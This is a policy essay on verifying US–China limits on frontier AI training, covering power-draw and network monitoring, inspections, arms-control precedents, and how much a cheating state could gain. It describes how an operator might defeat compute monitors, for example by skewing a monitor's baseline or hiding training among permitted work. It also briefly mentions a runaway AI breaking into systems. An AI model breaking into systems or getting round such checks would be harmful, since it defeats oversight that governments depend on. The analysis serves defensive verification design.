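Inspectors could measure the electricity that AI chips use to tell whether they are training a model. Training repeats the same kind of step, so the current follows a different pattern than when a model is answering questions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on recordings from 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program was 97 per cent accurate on families of models it had not seen before. For some disguised training, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding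 a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach in November. He recorded the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip while it did only permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different, without needing examples of cheating. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

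The test used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large hidden run should cause. Even then, an alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake.

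A monitor that raises no alarms may not be working properly. If the operator can influence the recordings of permitted work that the monitor learns from, it may learn to treat AI training as permitted and later fail to report it. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and regularly run known examples of training to check that the monitor detects them.

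Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising its type, because the same calculation can use more or less energy depending on how the chip performs it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone leave room for a great deal of hidden work. Much less can be hidden if inspectors can also rerun the declared work and measure it themselves. Their *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in the electricity use of a whole data centre, but so far only in simulations.

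Operators could fit sensors to existing data centres using fairly ordinary equipment. It is unclear how long it will take to make the method reliable across thousands of chips when an operator is trying to defeat it. Sensors expose less than inspecting the code would, but researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out how a model is built, so an agreement would have to restrict who sees the raw readings.

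### Checks inside chips and on networks

A chip with built-in security features could keep a protected record of what it runs. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer. Some chips already have such features, but nobody has shown that they can withstand tampering by a state that owns the chips and can work on them in its own laboratory. A state would also have to trust a chip that its rival might have designed or made. New designs generally take several years to reach mass production, and owners might have to replace their old chips. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that new chips could allow remote checks, while inspectors need physical access to existing ones.

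Devices on a data centre's network cables could be ready sooner. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe one that works as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of all data entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
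3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the work again and reports whether the results agree.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The operator can watch everything the device sends to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. But the device only covers data that crosses the boundary. It doesn't directly stop hidden training inside the boundary, and inspectors still have to make sure the results can't get out another way.

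Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but a version for a treaty would take much longer. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher test in Europe, in which an independent team will try to break its system. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company promises to publish failures as well as successes within 18 months. The system covers only 16 chips, and the company calls it "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

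The Institute for Progress estimates, optimistically, that barely 50 people worldwide work on these problems. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) drew over 100 researchers and engineers in May, but not all of them work on verification full time. A treaty would need basic computing methods, physical security, audits and checks on how devices are installed. Lucid Computing cites an assessment by Amodo that the computing methods have advanced well, while the other three are behind schedule.

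### Inspectors and whistleblowers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods for verification are not yet feasible, but concludes that inspectors can replace much of the missing technology if a state gives them enough access. AI Frontiers agrees, and considers tools that protect secrets from a hostile government helpful but not necessary.

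Inspectors can count chips, examine cables and ask what a cluster is doing. They can also interview staff and compare their accounts, though some people lie convincingly. Governments have long experience of nuclear inspections, but would have to recruit people who understand AI. A small team might be ready within a year. Inspectors would learn far more about a laboratory than a power sensor could measure, and their own government might want that information.

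A state that refused such access could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm they had no power. Barnett considers this a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of running existing models. The Institute for Progress warns that without better technology, an agreement reached today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and "pacing" might then become a euphemism for pausing.

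Whistleblowers can reveal violations that no inspector has thought to look for. A programme that protects and rewards them needs no new technology, and governments could set one up quickly. Whistleblowers could disclose anything they know, so Baker and colleagues recommend private reports with a narrow scope. They also say the programme's effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

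If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government could select loyal staff or frighten them all. American bills could protect employees of American companies, but would do little for a Chinese engineer who reported a state project.

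### How better methods weaken a compute limit

Compute limits are relatively easy to check because large training runs need many chips for a long time. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips would take about 145 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Satellites and power readings would have a good chance of revealing such a site, and inspectors would have several months to find out how it was being used.

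Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. MIRI's treaty proposal cites a rate at which the necessary compute falls to a third each year. At that rate, the same capability would take one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years, and about 3,700 chips could do the work in 145 days. Their servers would draw less than 5 megawatts, and the cluster would be well below the size that governments could probably detect from outside.

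Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies this range to the same 145-day run, with a middle value of 10.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,300 | 11,100 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,670 | 28 | Fewer than one |

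The last row shows how much the result depends on the estimate. Few people would expect a single chip to train a frontier model in three years, partly because a chip has limited memory. But even at the lowest rate, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after just over two years. A developer willing to wait longer could use fewer, since half as many chips would take twice as long.

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep blocking the same capability. Each reduction would bring more companies and smaller clusters under inspection. MIRI's draft treaty starts much lower, at 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, it would take more than five years before a training run of that size could match one that needs 5 × 10²⁶ today. That delay is useful, but eventually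 the limit would still have to fall, or governments would have to restrict research too, as MIRI's draft does.

### Which limits are hardest to check

Research restrictions are much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because a small group can develop new methods on ordinary computers. Inspectors could review code, and Barnett thinks other governments might notice if a country's best researchers disappeared into a secret programme. He expects watching researchers to work much less well once AI can do the research, because it would no longer reveal how much research was being done.

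Chips that run AI research agents look much like chips that serve customers, because both run a finished model to produce text or code. A power sensor might therefore confirm that no training was taking place but miss a research programme. To find it, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which is what a laboratory most wants to hide. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June, would take a simpler approach. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report internal models that can materially speed up AI research. The reports might help the American government, but China would still have to decide whether to believe them.

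Amodei's waiting period raises a similar problem, because inspectors would need to know when a company finished a new model and whether anyone used it to develop the next one. Amodo hopes to let a company prove that a cluster is running a particular approved model, which could show that researchers were still using the old one. But Amodei would allow safety work during the wait, so someone would have to judge whether an experiment was about safety. Embedded evaluators could ask the staff, though they would be most useful in a country that already let them into its laboratories.

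Military sites pose a different problem, because a state may be complying with the limits but unable to prove it. If it refuses to let foreigners into a secret base, its rival cannot rule out a hidden cluster or research programme there. Inspectors could partly address this by measuring the base's power supply and checking chip deliveries without entering the most sensitive rooms. These checks might rule out a cluster of 100,000 chips, but they would be of little use for ruling out a few hundred.

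An order to delete a dangerous model would be almost impossible to verify. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could destroy every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that none remained. It is therefore much easier to verify that nobody has started a forbidden training run than to control the model afterwards.

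### Is imperfect checking good enough?

Supporters of a limit can reply that verification only has to catch large violations in time, which is the aim of *AI breakout time*. Several weak checks can also be effective together. If three independent checks each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a forbidden run before it finishes, the run would escape all three only 6.4 per cent of the time. In practice, though, a government that controls the building, the staff and the police may be able to defeat several checks at once.

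Sceptics object that AI is software, which anyone can copy, and that the knowledge of how to build it cannot be taken back. Barnett agrees that progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that overall figures, such as the compute used for a model or the share of chips doing training, reveal too little about covert development. The paper calls for evidence about individual pieces of work, which would require more equipment and put secrets at greater risk.

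Both sides are right about different activities. Late detection is much more useful for large training runs than for research. Inspectors who stop a training run halfway leave the violator with an unfinished model and months of lost work, but a violator caught after forbidden research has succeeded keeps the new method whatever the penalty. How much delay in detection a state could tolerate depends on the terms of the agreement and on how the state can respond.

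A verification system that works when an agreement begins may also fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a model of a pause during which computing power continues to grow. A secret project then needs less and less time to reach the frontier, so other countries have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact figures depend on assumed values.

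Today a few hundred inspectors with broad access, together with chip records and satellites, could probably detect a training run on 100,000 chips before it finished. There is much less reason to be confident that they could detect secret research or small clusters. A government that would accept only checks that protect its secrets should assume that the technology for such checks is not ready.

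### A test that would settle the dispute

The Institute for Progress proposes a competition in which teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for catching others. Each cluster would use less than 1 megawatt, enough to power almost 800 H100 chips. The institute also wants companies to build a fully verifiable data centre and let intelligence agencies look for ways to evade its checks.

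The most convincing demonstration would combine these ideas at a larger scale, with American and Chinese inspectors. A data centre with several thousand chips would run ordinary commercial work for six months. An independent team with full control of the computers would try to hide training runs among that work, at times unknown to the inspectors. The inspectors would have to find each run within a few weeks, without accusing the operator whenever they saw something unusual. Another team would try to reconstruct the company's models and methods from everything the inspectors had received. Both countries could agree beforehand on how many missed runs, false alarms and leaks they would accept.

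The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo also cites, is a precedent for such a test. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty that limited the size of underground tests. An AI experiment would also need a search for hidden sites. Each government could place clusters of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 chips at undisclosed locations on its territory and see which the other could find. If even the largest remained hidden, inspecting declared data centres would not be enough to make a limit safe.

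## Terms on which a government could accept limits

Inspectors do not catch every violation immediately, so a government considering a limit on AI has to estimate how much ground it would lose to a cheating rival before it discovered the cheating and returned to full speed itself. If it could tolerate that loss, it could sign without having to trust the rival. Arms-control treaties have used several devices to keep such losses small, and negotiators could adapt most of them to AI.

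### How much ground a cheat could gain

Suppose two countries agree to run frontier development at a fraction *s* of full speed, and one of them secretly continues at full speed. Each month, the honest country falls behind by 1 − *s* months of full-speed progress. This continues for the *d* months it takes to detect the violation and the *r* months the honest country then needs to move chips and staff back to frontier work, so it falls behind by (1 − *s*)(*d* + *r*) months in total.

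If the United States slowed to half speed, then took four months to detect Chinese cheating and two more to return to full speed, it would lose three months of progress, and its lead would shrink from about seven months to four. If detection took 14 months, it would lose eight months and fall behind China. A 12-month delay in detection would erase the whole lead at half speed, while a delay of only five months would do so under a complete halt.

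The formula pessimistically assumes that the cheat can hide a full-sized project. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates, working at half speed takes only a quarter of the usual compute. A cheat that secretly added another quarter would work at about 71 per cent of full speed and gain 1.2 months in six, rather than the 3 months the formula gives. Under a halt, the same hidden quarter would gain 3 months, because the honest side would make no progress. Small hidden projects therefore matter more under a halt than under pacing.

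Recursive self-improvement makes the formula too optimistic. If the cheater automated its research and became three times as fast as today's laboratories, it would gain 15 months in the same six months. A seven-month lead could absorb some ordinary cheating, but not a gain that large.

### How earlier treaties protected their members

In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships by ratio. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. Many Japanese officers thought this too little to win a war. But Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference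 of 1921-22*.

He also obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, an American fleet advancing on Japan would be weaker without forward bases to resupply it. Japan accepted fewer ships because the United States would have to fight far from home.

The treaty capped the size and guns of each cruiser but set no ratio for their number, so the navies competed to build more of them, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. A ratio protects a state only if the state builds up to its allowance. Japan did and the United States did not, and in time the Japanese fleet reached about 80 per cent of American tonnage.

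SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles, froze launchers in 1972 at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States, according to *SALT Treaties*. Washington could accept the lower limit because it had more warheads and because the agreement did not count bombers and missiles at forward bases. In 1978, the United States had 574 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 156, according to figures that the two governments agreed on and FAS reproduces.

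Each side checked the other mainly with its own satellites. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both from interfering with the other's monitoring or using deliberate concealment to defeat it. This was easy to accept because the satellites were already in orbit and neither side had to admit inspectors. But satellites could count only silos, not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement also allowed modernisation, so both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, which increased the threat without adding launchers.

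Unequal numbers were also awkward to defend at home. Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the agreements had done nothing about the future offensive threat (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). The Senate approved the deal but asked for roughly equal limits in any later treaty.

The 1963 test ban shows how a government can hedge by keeping a capability in reserve in case a limit fails. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. American commanders had reason to worry about a breakout because in September 1961 the Soviet Union had ended an informal moratorium with a large series of tests, and the United States had needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere.

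The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore asked for four safeguards in return for their support, and President Kennedy promised them to the Senate before it voted. The United States would run an active programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong enough to retain their scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. In the formula, readiness shortens *r* and better detection shortens *d*. The safeguards won over sceptics but weakened the limit itself. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, so the treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the design of new weapons.

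The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it relied on inspectors. They watched crews destroy the missiles, visited declared sites at short notice, and for 13 years kept watch outside one missile factory in each country. They could check what left the factory but could not move freely inside it. Because the treaty abolished a whole class of missile, finding a single one would prove a violation, which is much easier than proving a breach of a ratio. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

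The inspections ended in 2001. In 2019 the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

### A secret violation and an open exit

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began.

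The Biological Weapons Convention permits work for protective and peaceful purposes, and a laboratory that develops vaccines can look much like one that develops weapons. The United States could accept such weak protection against cheating because it had already given up its own biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones to deter an attack. Governments could accept equally weak protection in an AI agreement only if a violator could not gain a decisive advantage, and Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both think a violator could.

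Japan left the naval treaties legally and openly. It gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty required two years' warning, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of a London conference meant to produce a successor treaty, after the other powers refused their demand for a "common upper limit", or parity. *Japan Withdraws*, a newspaper report from the time, quotes a Japanese spokesman as saying that his country did not mean to build up to the British and American level.

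The notice period warned the United States that Japan was leaving the treaty, though an exit clause could not make Japan want to stay. In 1934 Congress had already approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years, and the Navy had time to plan for a Pacific without limits on bases.

### The same devices for AI

If both countries started on the same day, neither would have to slow down first. In May 1972 the SALT negotiators agreed that both sides would observe the limits from the day of signature, before ratification, unless one gave notice that it did not intend to ratify. Washington and Beijing could likewise check each other's declared starting positions and then begin slowing development on the same day. But companies might rush to start large training runs before then. SALT let both sides finish launchers that were already under construction, and an AI agreement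 would probably have to allow runs in progress too. This exemption could matter more for AI, because a finished model might speed up work on every model after it, whereas a finished silo adds only one launcher. Each side should therefore list its unfinished runs before signing.

An agreed ratio of research compute would openly protect the leader's advantage. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, a ratio of 4 to 1, instead of today's 16 to 1, would give the United States a lead of 6.5 months from compute alone, before counting what Chinese laboratories gain by following. Many Japanese admirals found their share under the naval ratio of 5 to 3 humiliating, but the same ratio in compute would give the United States a lead of only 2.4 months, and it would lose most of its current advantage.

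Negotiators would also have to decide whose chips to count. In 1972 the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did so. The United States rejected the claim, the Soviet Union repeated it, and both signed without settling it. China could make a similar claim about American companies' data centres in the Gulf, and the United States could make one about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Leaving the question open again would be risky because a company can move computing work between countries much faster than a navy can build a submarine.

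Another term would let both countries continue to deploy existing models and use them for defence. This would protect companies' revenue and let engineers keep finding and fixing software flaws. But revenue from deployment also pays for more chips, which a company could later use for training, and research agents could go undetected among those that serve customers.

Reserve chips and staff would serve the purpose of Kennedy's safeguards. Anthropic has unintentionally given an example of reserve staff. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. They could return to their old jobs within weeks. If detection takes four months and development runs at half speed, cutting the restart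 time from two months to two weeks would reduce the loss from 3 months to 2.25. If restarting took eight months, as it almost did for atmospheric tests, the loss would be 6 months.

A reserve costs money because some chips sit idle or do less valuable work. It also makes leaving the agreement easier for both sides, and a rival may see it as preparation to cheat. Inspectors could reduce that suspicion by confirming that the idle chips stay idle.

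Staged steps would let the limit tighten as verification improves. SALT I was itself meant as a stage. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that would last five years while talks continued. The United States declared that if those talks failed to produce a fuller agreement in that time, it might have grounds to leave the companion treaty on missile defence. For AI, the formula suggests how far each stage could go. If a government will risk no more than 3 months of its lead and needs two months to restart, it can slow down this far:

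| Time to detect a violation | Slowest acceptable pace |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 81% of full speed |
| 10 months | 75% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 25% |
| 1 month | Complete halt |

The two countries could start at around 80 per cent and slow further only after inspectors had found test violations quickly enough. However, the first stage would do little for safety, and the later stages would come too late if AI became dangerous within a year.

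An exit clause protects a state whose situation changes. SALT I required a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that had put its supreme interests at risk. A state that withdraws openly gains no head start if both sides must keep the limit during the notice period and that period is longer than the time needed to restart development. Two years' notice, as in the naval treaty, would be far too long for AI. A state also needs a separate right to suspend its obligations at once if the other side cheats.

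Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a different kind of exit clause for companies. A company would promise not to advance faster than it safely could, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Such a clause might reassure a government, but almost any government believes its rival is less cautious, so "demonstrably" would have to mean that inspectors had confirmed the difference.

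A bargain over export controls would give China a direct reason to sign, though Amodei opposes this. Selling enough chips to raise the compute of Chinese laboratories by a quarter would shorten the American lead by about one month, according to a rough estimate based on the Institute for Progress's figures. Washington cannot take back chips it has sold, so it might prefer to offer rented computing in foreign data centres, which it could cut off after a violation. The November rules restrict this kind of access, so Washington could offer licences under them in exchange for China's agreement. Inspectors would also know where the rented chips were. The drawback for Beijing is that it would depend on computing that Washington controls. It has already kept many approved Nvidia chips out of the mainland to protect its own industry, and it may want a promise that Washington cannot cancel the access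 at will.

### If both countries adopted a waiting period

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a mild limit for two governments to try first. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

The honest side's loss to a cheat depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every six months and its researchers must wait 90 days to use it, so the wait applies half the time. If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, researchers using the old one work at 80 per cent of full speed during the wait and average 90 per cent over the six months. If a violation goes unnoticed for four months, the honest side loses 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 months of research. Restart time adds little to the loss,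 because a company can give its researchers access to a finished model within days.

| Research speed with the new model | Loss if detection takes 4 months | 14 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 0.4 months | 1.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 1 month | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 months | 5.3 months | 13.5 months |

A 60-day wait would reduce every figure by a third. These estimates are simplified, because a country that cheated would also start to get new models sooner. Still, if new models speed up research only a little, the United States could miss a Chinese violation for three years and remain ahead. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the seven-month lead would last 28 months, and if each quadrupled it, the lead would last about 19 months. The wait is therefore easiest to accept today, when it slows progress least.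 It would become risky once AI did most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants it.

Detection would probably be slow, since a company can use a model in secret without any unusual training run. Auditors would have to recognise when people were using AI to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to need the same skill under the rule it prefers, a cap on the risk a company may create.

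Two details that work in a national law would cause problems in an agreement between countries. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. An American agency could extend only the American wait, so the two governments would have to agree on extensions or accept that the more worried one falls behind. Customers would not have to wait, so a Chinese laboratory with access to a new American model could use it for research before its developer could. The agreement would therefore have to cover the use of any new model, including a rival's.

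Anthropic's own trial delays research much less. If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, each 14-day wait sets the company back by less than three days of progress.

### The military exemption

A limit on frontier AI would affect the armed forces even if it did not mention them, because they use the same models as everyone else. On 23 September, hours before Xi arrived in the United States, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI portal, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI before. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States could not afford to lose the race, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

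Even if a limit bound both countries, a defence ministry would have to plan for the possibility that its rival's army was cheating, and it would have to fight if the treaty failed.

Cyber operations explain much of the demand for an exemption. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has been testing Anthropic's Mythos model on American military networks and searching for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean ones. NSA officials argue that repairing military systems would be much harder without the model. The NSA was doing this while the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but about a month later it said they did not have to do so immediately. If the government could not give up a strong model when it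 wanted to punish the maker, it would be unlikely to give up the next one for a treaty.

Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the Pentagon's January memo treats the race as a settled fact, although nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning. An exemption would have the same weakness, because the ministry would claim that national security required it and the evidence would be secret.

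Lawmakers have often exempted the military from AI rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. Those texts mainly govern how people use AI. An exemption from a limit on training would go much further, because a government could then develop the models that the limit was meant to delay.

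A general-purpose model has no military design that an inspector could recognise. If a ministry hired a laboratory to train one for intelligence analysis, the same model could also write software or develop its own successor. Suppose an agreement exempts military work, and each country limits its other work to half speed by using a quarter of its research compute, then spends another quarter on exempt work. Parrack estimates that each would be working at 71 per cent of full speed. Inspection would not help, because neither would have broken the agreement. If only one country used the exemption, it would gain about 2.5 months a year on the other, so each would have to assume that the other was using it fully. Under a halt, only the exempt laboratories would still advance.

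The exemption would also leave some of the most dangerous systems outside the limits. Senator Richard Blumenthal has pointed out that a runaway AI that breaks into other systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation, Népszava reports. A military AI agent may have access to weapons and classified networks, and secrecy would keep outside researchers from noticing its faults.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids the problem by applying the same limits to military training. If defence ministries would not accept that, governments could exempt military use of AI but not the training of stronger models. The armed forces could then run existing models, adapt them to their own data and build them into drones or planning tools. They could also receive new models before anyone else. Under an order that Trump signed in June, companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to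 certain frontier models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Early access is voluntary and the order creates no licensing system, but a treaty could leave the arrangement in place. The military would lose the stronger models it might otherwise have had, and would have to accept that its rival lost them too.

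Another compromise would count military compute towards the national total. Each government could decide how much of its allowance to use for secret work, as a navy decided which ships to build within its tonnage limit. Inspectors would see only chip deliveries and power readings, so the ministry would keep most of its secrets, though they could tell the size of its programme from the readings. Every chip the ministry used would also leave one fewer for American companies. But inspectors could not check whether a secret site was automating AI research, so this compromise works better for a cap on compute than for a waiting period.

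A narrower exemption could cover defensive cyber work, but as with the Biological Weapons Convention, a state could easily hide offensive work behind a defensive purpose. One test would be whether an agency tells software companies about the flaws it finds so that they can fix them. An agency that wanted to use a flaw against China would keep it secret. The NSA does both defensive and offensive work, and would probably resist a rule that made it give up the offensive work.

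Governments could also agree on an emergency waiver. The naval treaty allowed a member at war to suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, after giving notice. An AI agreement could likewise allow a country under attack to resume training after giving notice. The rival would certainly respond, so the limit might collapse during a crisis, when both countries would be most likely to take risks with untested systems.

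Whatever the compromise, rules against losing control should also apply to the military. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the existential risk a company may create at 1 per cent a month. A secret laboratory should not be allowed to exceed that cap just because its purpose is military, and the cap is already permissive, since 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. For a compute limit, counting military compute in the national total seems the most promising compromise, because it is the only one that lets the ministry choose its own projects without weakening the limit.

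### Why the weaker side may refuse

Terms that protect the American lead also keep China behind. If China cheated by continuing development at half speed, and the United States took six months to detect it and restart its own work, the American lead would fall from seven months to four. If the United States cheated in the same way and China took as long to respond, China would fall from seven months behind to ten. If China instead took 14 months to detect the cheating and two to restart, it would be 15 months behind. Because China has no lead to absorb such a loss, it needs faster detection than the United States does, and would want more intrusive inspections of American laboratories, which have the most secrets to protect.

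China's willingness to accept a fixed gap depends on how it expects the gap to change in a race. Its leaders would have reason to refuse a freeze at seven months if they think they can cut the gap to three within two years, and reason to accept one if they expect chip controls to widen it to 12. This is the best argument for Anthropic's view that a longer lead would improve the American bargaining position. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted a compromise on cruisers partly because he believed Japan would lose an arms race. But threats can fail. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, an American admiral told the Japanese that "unlimited wealth" would back an American build-up if they refused the ratio, and the conference ended without a deal.

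The loser of a bargain also has to defend it at home. When Japan accepted 60 per cent in 1922, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji declared that war with America had begun that day, and he spent the next decade demanding 70 per cent. The 1930 treaty gave Japan almost 70 per cent in auxiliary ships as a whole but little more than 60 in heavy cruisers, and the dispute over it deeply divided the navy. Prime Minister Hamaguchi was shot six weeks after he won final approval of the treaty, and he later died. By the mid-1930s Japan insisted on parity. The U.S. Naval Institute history concludes that years of negotiation had turned fleets into measures of status as well as safety. A published ratio could turn AI compute into a measure of status too, and Chinese critics already describe American proposals for a slowdown as a plan to keep their country down.

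Under the 1930 treaty, the United States softened the ratio by agreeing not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan's share would reach about 72 per cent in 1935 before it declined. An AI agreement could go further and let the gap narrow by a set amount. If American laboratories worked at half speed and Chinese ones at three-quarters, a seven-month gap would shrink to four months in a year. Both could then work at half speed. If China cheated during the first year by working at full speed, and the United States needed six months to detect this and recover, the lead would shrink by 3 months in that time instead of the agreed 1.5.

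Congress might reject such terms, just as the Senate, after SALT I, rejected unequal limits in any future treaty. The fortification freeze of 1922 suggests a concession the United States could make without giving up any of its lead in AI. If China accepted a ratio, the United States could limit the systems that would turn that lead into a military threat to China, such as space-based interceptors. China would still be behind in AI, but it would have less reason to fear that the United States could disarm it.
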